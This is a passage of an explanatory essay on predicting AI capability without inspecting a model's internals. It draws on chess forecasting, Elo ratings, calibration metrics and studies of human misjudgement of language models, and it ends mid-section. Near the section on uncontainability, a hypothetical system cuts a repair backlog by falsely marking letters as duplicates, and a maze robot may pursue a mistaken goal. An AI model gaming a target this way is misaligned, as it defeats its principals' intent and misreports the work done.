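# Predicting what an AI system can do without knowing how it works inside

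## What it means to model a mind from the outside

People who use AI systems often have to predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. For example, the manager of a housing association receives several hundred repair letters a month and wants a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to written input) to turn each one into a work order for a plumber or an electrician. Nobody has tested the system on this task. The manager has only a record of its answers to other tasks, each marked right or wrong. From that record, she has to judge which letters, if any, to give it.

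The manager needs a model of the system that is simpler than the system itself but still lets her make predictions, much as an engineer uses a model of a bridge. A *functional model* relates a system's inputs and circumstances to what the system achieves, and contains no testable claims about its insides. "It handles letters that report one fault but makes mistakes when a letter reports several" is a small functional model. A *mechanistic model* specifies which internal parts produce the behaviour, so someone could prove it wrong by looking inside. "It holds each fault in a separate group of internal units, and it has only three such groups" would be a mechanistic model of the same weakness. Both models lead her to expect trouble with letters that report several faults, but only the mechanistic model would be false if the groups didn't exist.

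A functional model deliberately leaves out most of the system. The idea is much older than language models, and early statements of it were about chess programs.

### One chess program, three ways to predict it

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

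From the *physical stance*, the observer predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, following the electrical input through every component until the machine prints a move. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice, because there are too many variables for any calculator to handle. People use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns. For example, an opponent who sees that the machine is unplugged can predict with great confidence that it won't make a move.

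From the *design stance*, the observer knows the program and predicts what it will do by working through its instructions. What the machine is made of does not matter so long as each part does its job. Suppose the program examines every line of play four moves deep and then counts the pieces. An observer who knows this can predict that it will take a pawn offered as bait if the trap closes on the sixth move. The prediction fails if a component breaks.

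From the *intentional stance*, the observer ignores both circuits and program. She supposes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and certain information (the rules, the position on the board), and asks what the most rational move would be. Philosophers use "intentional" to cover beliefs, desires and other states that are about something, not just doing a thing on purpose. If her queen is undefended, she can predict that the machine will take it without knowing any programming. The method fails on the bait pawn, because the most rational move is to leave the pawn alone, but a program that looks four moves ahead takes it. Intentional predictions also fail when no single move is best, or when the observer plays worse than the machine and cannot find its move, though she may still be right to expect to lose.

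Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent could use only the intentional stance. He did not think anyone had to decide whether the computer really has beliefs, since an opponent would predict the same moves either way. He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter, because an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman will each want a different one.

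A prediction based on a system's circuits or program uses a mechanistic model, and one based on its goals and information uses a functional model. Dennett's stances do not fit this division perfectly. He allowed that a player starts with a high opinion of the machine's rationality and lowers it wherever the machine's play reveals flaws. He also noted that when a person's behaviour defeats intentional prediction, an observer with enough evidence of that person's patterns of response can predict from those patterns. He counted this as a kind of design stance, although the observer has never looked inside. The manager's rule about long letters is similar. It describes the system by what it is good at, as the intentional stance would, but it relies on a record of successes and failures instead of assuming that the system is rational.

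### The knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell reached a similar idea from engineering. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as physical devices, circuits, logic and the program. Someone working at one level can mostly ignore the levels beneath, so a programmer need not know about circuits. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed a level above the program, where the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. A single law, the *principle of rationality*, governs its behaviour: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

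Newell defined knowledge by its role in this law, as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the law. This description leaves out how the agent stores and retrieves its knowledge. To predict what the agent will do, the observer infers its goals from its past behaviour, looks at their shared surroundings, and works out what she would do there if she had those goals. Because she uses her own reasoning, she does not need a theory of how the agent reasons.

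The principle often fails to pick out one action. If several actions serve a goal, it allows them all, and if the agent has two goals, an added rule favours the actions that serve both. Even with such rules, the principle can fail to predict what the agent will do. Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides her rival, and signals to her lover which one to open. Even if we knew everything she knows and wants, we couldn't tell which door she chose.

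Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete because it misses entire ranges of behaviour. It works well for predicting that a person can find the bedroom in his own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but poorly for predicting whether a person still remembers a telephone number he has just looked up, because that depends on memory, which the description omits. Newell's remedy was to mix levels. People do this in everyday psychology when they add rough facts about forgetting, haste and stress to their picture of what others know and want, and he thought that such mixtures often predict better than the knowledge level alone.

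Newell believed that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he held that the knowledge level exists in the machine as much as its circuits do, while Dennett treated the stance as something the observer adopts. For someone making predictions, this disagreement matters less than whether the system obeys the principle at all. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, calls a system "predictable at the knowledge level" if an observer can predict its behaviour by applying the principle.

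Language models have uneven abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that these models may solve very hard college-level mathematics yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. An observer who assumed only that a model was rational would expect it to manage the simple problems if it knew enough to solve the hard ones. Because that expectation can be wrong, she has to measure what the model can do.

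### Why the observer may have no choice

Many AI systems are available only through a company's servers, where users send text and receive text in return. The company keeps the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine the system's output. Zhou and colleagues studied 15 language models, including six from OpenAI that they could reach only in this way. They could not list a size for four of those six.

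The other nine had public weights, but these are hard to interpret. The largest, a Llama model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Reading one every second would take nearly 13,000 years, and the reader would then have the raw material for a physical-stance prediction but no account of what the numbers do. Researchers can copy such a system, run it and measure any part of it, and still lack a description that would let them predict its next mistake. Newell made much the same point about people, who know little of each other's internal workings and have to predict each other anyway. There are good arguments for looking inside when one can, the plainest being Dennett's, that only the physical stance predicts a malfunction, but they don't help a manager who has only a record of answers.

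### Performance, capability, ability and propensity

Suppose a system that adds up invoices always gets two-digit sums right and gets six-digit sums right half the time. One tester gives it 80 two-digit sums and 20 six-digit sums, and it scores 90%. Another gives it 20 two-digit sums and 80 six-digit sums, and it scores 60%. Each percentage is a *performance*, the score a system gets on one set of tasks. The system is the same in both tests, but the scores differ because the mix of *items* (the single questions or tasks that a tester scores) is different.

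Adding numbers is a *capability*, something the system can do under good conditions when someone sets it the task. An *ability* is a capability expressed as a number on a scale. If we use the number of digits in a sum as its *demand level*, meaning how much of the ability it requires, then the system's ability is six, because it succeeds half the time on six-digit sums. Under this convention, which Zhou and colleagues use, a system with an ability of six has even odds at level six and is reliable only some way below that level. Unlike the two percentages, the ability comes out the same whichever test one uses to estimate it. A list of a system's abilities on several scales is its *ability profile*.

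Suppose the system tends to round totals to the nearest hundred unless the user asks for an exact figure. That is a *propensity*, something a system tends to do rather than something it can do. On a test that expects exact totals but does not ask for them, the system would score close to zero, and a tester would be wrong to conclude that it cannot add. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines competence as having a capability and performance as showing it successfully, and likewise notes that a failure to perform need not mean the competence is missing.

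Predicting what a system will do depends on its propensities as well as its capabilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very capable of assigning staff to tasks but assigns them badly because it is biased by age or gender. They also point out that more ability at addition never makes a sum harder, whereas both too much and too little of a propensity can cause failure. In another example, a system that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does. Each item therefore has a range within which the propensity does no harm, and the pattern of failures across many items shows where a system's propensity lies on the scale.

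Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models and predicted success better from propensities and capabilities together than from either alone. They had first pushed the models' propensities in one direction or the other, and had written easy questions so that lack of capability would not hide the effect. They say that other factors often dominate on ordinary test sets. The experiments therefore show that propensities can add predictive information, but not how much they add in everyday use.

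### Two measures of a good forecast

Three colleagues each write down the probability that the system will handle each of ten letters correctly, and then the manager tries it on those letters. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Letter | Faults reported | Result | Graded forecast | Flat forecast | Gloomy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | one | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
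| 3 | one | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | one | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | two | success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 | two | failure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 7 | several | success | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | several | failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 9 | several | failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | several | failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **AUROC** | | | **0.875** | **0.5** | **1** |
| **Calibration error** | | | **0.06** | **0** | **0.46** |

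*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a forecaster tells successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. In the graded forecast, the success has the higher number in 19 pairs, the two are tied in four, and the failure has the higher number in one (letter 7 against letter 6). The AUROC is therefore (19 + 2) / 24 = 0.875.

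*Calibration error* measures how closely the forecast probabilities match the success rates. It is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the mean forecast and the share of successes, with each group weighted by its size. The graded forecast gave 0.9 to four letters that all succeeded, a gap of 0.1. It gave 0.5 to two letters, of which one succeeded, a gap of zero. It gave 0.2 to four letters, of which one succeeded, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is therefore (4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.06, though ten letters are far too few for a reliable figure. Zhou and colleagues, who use both measures, sort thousands of forecasts into ten probability ranges of equal width.

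A forecast can be perfect on one of the two measures and poor on the other. The gloomy forecaster ranked every success above every failure, yet put 0.3 on letters that always succeeded. The flat forecaster wrote 0.6 for all ten letters. Six of them succeeded, so the calibration error is zero, but all 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The manager could use the flat forecast to estimate how many work orders her staff will have to redo, but not to decide which letters to keep away from the system. For that decision, she needs the graded forecast or, failing that, the gloomy one.

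A flat forecast uses a system's average score as its chance of success on every item. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Chinese company, scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Zhou and colleagues observe that this figure does not help anyone judge the model's chances on a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. They add that the average is well calibrated only on items like those that produced it, so it can lose its calibration on items that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the cases used to build the forecast. If next month's letters all report several faults and the system again handles one in four, the flat forecast of 0.6 will be off by 0.35, and the graded forecast by 0.05.

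## Deciding what to predict: outcomes, success rates or exact actions

The housing manager's three colleagues each forecast whether the system would handle a letter correctly. They could instead have predicted the exact wording of every work order, or only how many of the ten orders somebody would have to redo. A forecaster has to decide first how detailed the prediction should be, because that choice determines what evidence she needs and sometimes whether she can make a useful forecast at all. For example, a weak chess player who can't guess a champion's next move can still be nearly certain who will win.

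### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what he expected to see when he believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was very good at chess. The belief changed only his forecast of the result. If Kasparov played "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, thinking Kasparov the better player raised the probability Yudkowsky gave to a Kasparov win. It didn't help him predict moves, because he was a weak player and could only guess the best move he could find himself, whichever of the two was playing. His forecast leaves open the final position on the board, but a win for Mr. G would be evidence against it.

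Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. Forecasts of physical systems usually cover the intermediate steps too. If a coin on a table turns over once a minute, the rule that gives its face after a hundred minutes also gives its face after 37. The airport forecast covers only the arrival, and it depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough to get there and knowing the streets.

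This is a functional model, closely related to Dennett's intentional stance. The observer still assumes that the player has a goal, but she only has to believe that the player can find good moves, without working out the most rational one herself.

As an observer becomes more confident of a chess program's strength, she becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If she could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move in any position, she could make those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. So if she plays worse than Deep Blue, she cannot predict all its moves. This argument applies only where perfect play is out of reach, unlike in noughts and crosses, where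 any careful adult can match the best possible player.

A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, and it is Dennett's design stance again, but it would take far too long. The article allows for this by limiting its claim to prediction without a machine's help. The argument therefore applies only to what an observer can foresee with her own skill in the time she has, and the moves remain knowable in principle.

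The argument from copying also doesn't rule out good guesses. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that even he can predict that Kasparov will probably not open by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares, and that Kasparov will not allow checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it. The forecaster can also give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but, like the flat forecast for the ten letters, gives her no reason to expect one move over another. Many forecasts are more informative than this but less than certain, and the argument doesn't show how good a weaker player's forecasts can be. She might guess most of a champion's moves, because many are obvious, and still lose because she misses the few that decide the game.

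A stronger player can also find it hard to predict a weaker player's exact moves. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays said that Kasparov would find a beginner's moves harder to predict than the beginner would find his. Kasparov can be sure that the beginner will eventually leave a piece undefended, but he can't tell when. Predicting exact moves requires predicting mistakes as well as good ideas, which Yudkowsky calls a problem of psychology rather than chess. Similarly, someone who is better at arithmetic than a language model may have no idea which sum it will get wrong.

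### Coins, pinball and thermostats

The chess forecast may be no more remarkable than a forecast about coin tosses. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, nobody can predict any single toss, but the number of heads will fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised a similar objection using the example of a pinball machine. The ball's path is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows that gravity, which nobody considers intelligent, will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

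Another reader replied by describing a simplified machine in which a ball falls through a set of tubes and goes left or right at random at each junction. Anyone who knows the odds at every junction can calculate where the ball is likely to finish, without thinking about where it is "trying" to go. With Kasparov, an observer who knows the odds on each move also has to know that he is trying to win.

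A thought experiment by Yudkowsky shows the difference between predicting moves and predicting outcomes. He imagines writing down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. He calls this opponent RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". In any given position, he makes the same forecast for RYK's move as for Kasparov's, but he expects to beat RYK easily and lose badly to Kasparov. When RYK makes a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a random blunder, whereas Kasparov has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

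An observer can therefore give the same odds to every move by a stronger player and by a random number generator, yet forecast opposite results. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains why. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but no player can work them all out. A surprising move by a stronger player, unlike one by a random number generator, is evidence about consequences the observer has not foreseen.

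The reply answers the objection, but it does not show that intelligence is what makes results predictable. A third reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. He could predict the temperature months ahead but not when the heating would switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A thermostat is not intelligent, but its results are predictable because it keeps correcting towards a target. He added that an observer can detect such a system without opening it by noticing that the result stays the same while the actions vary.

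A long enough record can also replace knowledge of the goal. Someone who had never heard of checkmate could still bet sensibly on Kasparov after seeing a list of his past results. Knowing the goal helps most in situations the record doesn't cover, such as when the friend sets off from a street where he has never lived.

### When a result is predictable

If Anyone Builds It extends the claim from chess to the world in general, saying that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever it is steering towards. But chess meets several conditions that other settings may not.

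To predict the outcome, the observer has to know the system's goal. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that if he doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing, he can't predict whether black or white will win, however highly he rates Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. For systems that learn from examples, the goal is much less certain. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting the behaviour of AI systems, describe a robot that people train to find the red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to seek out red, in which case it might paint the ground red once it has some paint. They argue that to find out which it learned, someone already has to predict what the robot will do. If the robot's goal is just a summary of how it behaves, using the goal to predict the behaviour is circular.

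The reasoning is less circular than they suggest, because an observer can infer a goal from behaviour in some situations and use it to predict behaviour in others, as people do with each other every day. But this relies on the new situations being like the old ones, and a robot with its first pot of paint is in a situation unlike those she has seen. Knowing that a system is highly capable doesn't make it safer to assume that she has inferred the right goal.

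Skill also has to decide the result. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how soon skill stops deciding it in an idealised pinball game with three round disks. Two possible paths of the ball, a tiny distance x apart, strike a disk of radius R at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2x/R. Over the distance L to the next disk, the gap widens to at least 2Lx/R. With a radius of 2 cm and 5 cm between disks, the gap grows at least fivefold at every bounce. After 12 bounces, a gap the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes at least 5¹² times as wide, or 2.4 cm, and one path hits a disk that the other misses. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so no amount of intelligence lets a player plan beyond about 12 bounces.

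Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts observes that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. To predict whether skill will affect the score, a forecaster therefore has to consider how far a player can avoid chance, as well as how much chance the game contains. Sometimes the starting position decides the result instead. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a superintelligence that starts a chess game with only its king and pawns. A casual player with a full set of pieces would beat it.

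The last condition concerns options that the observer has not thought of. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses that term for an agent when an observer cannot imagine all its possible strategies in advance. Someone in the eleventh century might have thought of cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces. The same person would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because nobody then knew the facts that explain why it works. A system can surprise people in this way without being cleverer than them overall, if it searches among options that they find hard to think about.

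Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but Arbital notes that the novice can be sure it won't reach out and upset the board. Win, draw and loss are therefore the only possible outcomes, and the forecast can still be right when the program plays moves the novice never imagined. For systems that can act outside a game, the list of outcomes may be incomplete. Suppose the manager gives a system access to the association's records and tells it to reduce the number of outstanding repairs. She might correctly predict that the number will fall, but not that the system will achieve this by marking half the letters as duplicates.

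### The Elo rating

Chess players already use a very small functional model. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player one number. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91. After each game, the organisers change a player's rating by a fixed multiple of the actual score minus the expected score. If the multiple is 20, a player facing an opponent rated 200 points lower gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

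The formula also predicts results between players who have never met. If Anna is rated 200 points above Ben, and Ben 200 above Carla, then Anna should score 0.91 against Carla. This could be wrong, because the model assumes that one scale is enough, and Carla might have a style that gives Anna trouble. The opponent's rating works as a demand level, and a player's own rating is the level at which she scores half, as in the invoice example.

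The rating doesn't predict individual moves or how the expected score divides between wins and draws. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The rating also applies only to games from the normal starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human, would drop to about 1500 without its queen, well below a master's 2200. The conditions of play also affect the rating. In *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (2015), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan noted that one list, which allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves, rated the best programs above 3370, while lists with other time limits rated them in the 3100s.

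### Assessing play and predicting it

Regan examines chess games for signs that a player has had secret help from a computer. He separates *skill assessment* (how well people did) from *prediction* (how well they will do). An Elo rating serves as a prediction for the next tournament, but it is based only on results and opponents' ratings. To assess skill, Regan ignores both and rates the quality of the moves, using chess programs much stronger than any human to evaluate the available moves.

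A chess player's results and moves can indicate different levels of skill. In April 2015, a player rated 2115 won a tournament in San Sebastián, beating opponents rated 2356, 2412 and 2563 in the last three rounds. By the Elo formula, his expected scores in those games were 0.20, 0.15 and 0.07, so his chance of winning all three was at most about 1 in 460, and there were rumours of cheating. Regan rated his moves at 2455, which was high for this player but within the normal range of variation. He had been in a lost position against the strongest of the three and had been lucky in the round before. Moves provide more information than results, because 50 to 100 games contain 1,200 to 2,400 usable moves, but a rating based on moves from a single tournament still has a margin of error of 200 to 300 points either way.

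Regan also predicts moves, but he sets odds on all the options, as a bookmaker would, instead of naming the next move. He then checks whether the odds are right on average over hundreds of turns. For each option, his model takes δ, a scaled measure of how much worse the option is than the best move, and calculates exp(−(δ/s)^c), where s and c describe the player's skill. The result is 1 for a move as good as the best and shrinks towards 0 as the mistake gets bigger. A smaller s, which indicates a stronger player, makes it shrink sooner, so the model predicts fewer small errors. A further step turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1.

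Assessing moves well may not be enough to predict which ones a player will choose. In Regan's data, when a chess program gave two moves exactly the same value and the player chose one of them, the player chose the one the program had listed first 57 to 59% of the time, without seeing the list. Regan traced the effect to how programs sort moves. They search a few moves ahead, then further, and leave tied moves in their earlier order, so the move listed first had usually looked better in the shallower search. That move tends to look better to people too. To predict the player's choice, a forecaster therefore needs to know how good each move looks to somebody who hasn't searched as far, as well as its final value.

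Even the best chess players are much more likely to find the right move when its strength is visible early. Players rated above 2700 found it 70% of the time when it looked about as good at first as it did after a deep search, but only 30% of the time when its value rose steeply as the search went deeper. A single rating per player cannot capture that difference.

### Questions for an evaluator

The manager seldom needs to predict the exact wording of a work order, because she can run the system and read the output. She needs different records to answer her other questions.

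To decide whether to give the system a particular letter, she needs past letters that were marked individually, each with a note of anything that might make it hard, such as the number of faults it reports. An average isn't enough, as the flat forecast showed. She also needs enough failures to learn from. If the system fails on 5% of letters, 200 marked letters will include only about ten failures.

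To plan *next month's workload*, she needs to test the system on a random sample of the kind of letters she expects to receive. She doesn't need to know which letters cause trouble. If the system handles 80 out of 100 correctly, its success rate is probably between 72% and 88%, so out of 300 letters her staff should expect to redo between 36 and 84 orders. If the mix of letters is likely to change, she should measure the success rate for each kind separately and weight the results by the new mix.

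She may worry more about one rare and serious mistake, such as an order to cut off the gas to the wrong flat. She then needs to predict how often the system makes that kind of mistake, however it is worded. Checking 300 letters and finding no such mistake should reassure her only a little, because a system that makes it in one letter out of 100 on average would still have about a 5% chance of writing 300 letters without it.

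If she is thinking of waiting for the next system, she will have no record of it, and even a very detailed record of the present one won't help much. She needs the scores of many earlier systems on the same tasks to see how scores changed from one system to the next.

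## How well people's own impressions predict AI performance

Few people keep records like these. Most try a system on a handful of tasks, notice what it gets right and wrong, and generalise, as they would with a new colleague. This is also a functional model, though an informal one. It takes almost no effort and works fairly well for colleagues, but less well for AI systems, because the tasks they fail are not always the ones people find hard.

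### Judging a system like a new colleague

Suppose the housing manager has hired a clerk and can't yet tell whether he is good or poor at the job. To use invented numbers, a good clerk gets 99% of easy letters and 60% of hard letters right, and a poor one gets 80% and 20%. If she starts out thinking the two are equally likely, one mistake on an easy letter should make her 95% sure that he is poor, because poor clerks make such mistakes 20 times as often as good ones. A mistake on a hard letter should make her only 67% sure. A success is stronger evidence on a hard letter, where it should make her 75% sure that he is good, than on an easy one, where it should make her only 55% sure.

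Now suppose she is judging a language model whose mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard. A good model gets 90% of all letters right and a poor one 60%. A mistake on any letter should make her 80% sure that the model is poor. If she reasons as she did about the clerk, she will react too strongly to a mistake on an easy letter and too weakly to a mistake on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems people found easy, and its results did not correlate with human difficulty. Participants, who were paid for accuracy, still expected ChatGPT to do worse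 on problems that people found harder. For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, they lowered their forecast for a randomly chosen person by 6.5 points and their forecast for ChatGPT by 3.2. They also reacted more strongly when ChatGPT failed an easy problem or solved a hard one.

The same habit can put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a chatbot that answers parenting questions, and most of its answers were very useful. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy, and others were stranger. Of the parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

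A later experiment did not find the expected effect, that people would value an AI tool less after seeing it make errors on easy tasks rather than hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the study to detect a gap of about five cents, so a small effect remains possible. They suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. This pattern was clear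 because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the errors were all at one end.

### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes mathematically how people informally reason about an AI system's performance. Its *human generalization function* gives the probability a person would assign to a system answering one question correctly after seeing the system's answer to another.

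Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another, and let them revise their estimate. The survey covered 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles, and produced 18,972 examples. People didn't change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that seemed likely to change them. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants in the same project were good at judging whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at judging this for language models.

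Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can give worse results if it leads people to misjudge its limits. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and people use it only for that, so it is always right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. People conclude that it is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of problem. If they ask equal numbers of each, it is wrong a third of the time.

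They then looked for this effect in eight real models. They trained a small language model on the survey to estimate what people would believe, and compared those beliefs with the models' actual answers, scoring each case as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, and α is the weight on mistakes. Someone with weight α should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

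This result is weaker than it sounds. With so much weight on mistakes, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would have been, on average, in a model on the questions it got wrong. For both models, people would have put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at slightly over 60%, only a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4. Because the score is an average over mistakes, GPT-4 doesn't score better for making fewer of them. The experiment shows that people can't easily tell which questions a strong model will fail, but it doesn't show that they would be safer with a weak one.

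People may predict AI performance poorly partly because they treat ability as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Human difficulty and AI difficulty

Projection would be a good method if AI systems found exactly the same tasks hard as people do. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this is true for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The researchers used five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. They scored every item from 0 to 100 by how many people would expect to fail it.

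On average, the models did worse on items that people found harder, so a person's sense of difficulty helps to rank tasks. In the mathematics experiment, however, ChatGPT's results had no correlation with human difficulty. The range of tasks probably explains much of the difference between these findings, since additions of up to 100 digits vary far more in difficulty than problems from one school test.

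But the models were unreliable even on easy items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and no Llama model reached 60% on the easiest items. The exception was easy science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect. A model that added 50-digit numbers correctly could still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". Older models had often failed to give a usable answer, so users could at least see that something was wrong, but the newer ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

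People didn't reliably catch these mistakes. In a second study, participants judged whether models' outputs were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Outside these cases, they accepted a notable share of wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty.

The Nature study included no models that reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A collection of failures shows that the problem persisted, but not how common it was.

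More recent work suggests that what people find difficult still only partly matches what AI finds difficult. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for this. Models can also miss words that most people find. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which used puzzles that restricted the available letters, 83% of people found the word "loll", while models missed it 98% of the time.

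Whether better models become more like people depends on the task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of confusing sentences by difficulty and found that larger models' rankings were generally closer to people's. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of experiments in which models marked pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with each other and how well a model agreed with them. Human markers tend to disagree when the marking rules are vague, whereas a model may go wrong because a child has spelled a word oddly.

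Anthropic reported in 2026 that the longer models reason, the less consistent their errors become from one attempt to the next. A person who sees a model fail a long task once may therefore learn little about whether it would fail the same task again.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (first version 2023, final version 2026), is the best-known test of how much these misjudgements harm people's work. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks that people do better with AI and tasks that they do worse with it. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard can fall on opposite sides. The 758 participants worked for the Boston Consulting Group. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it.

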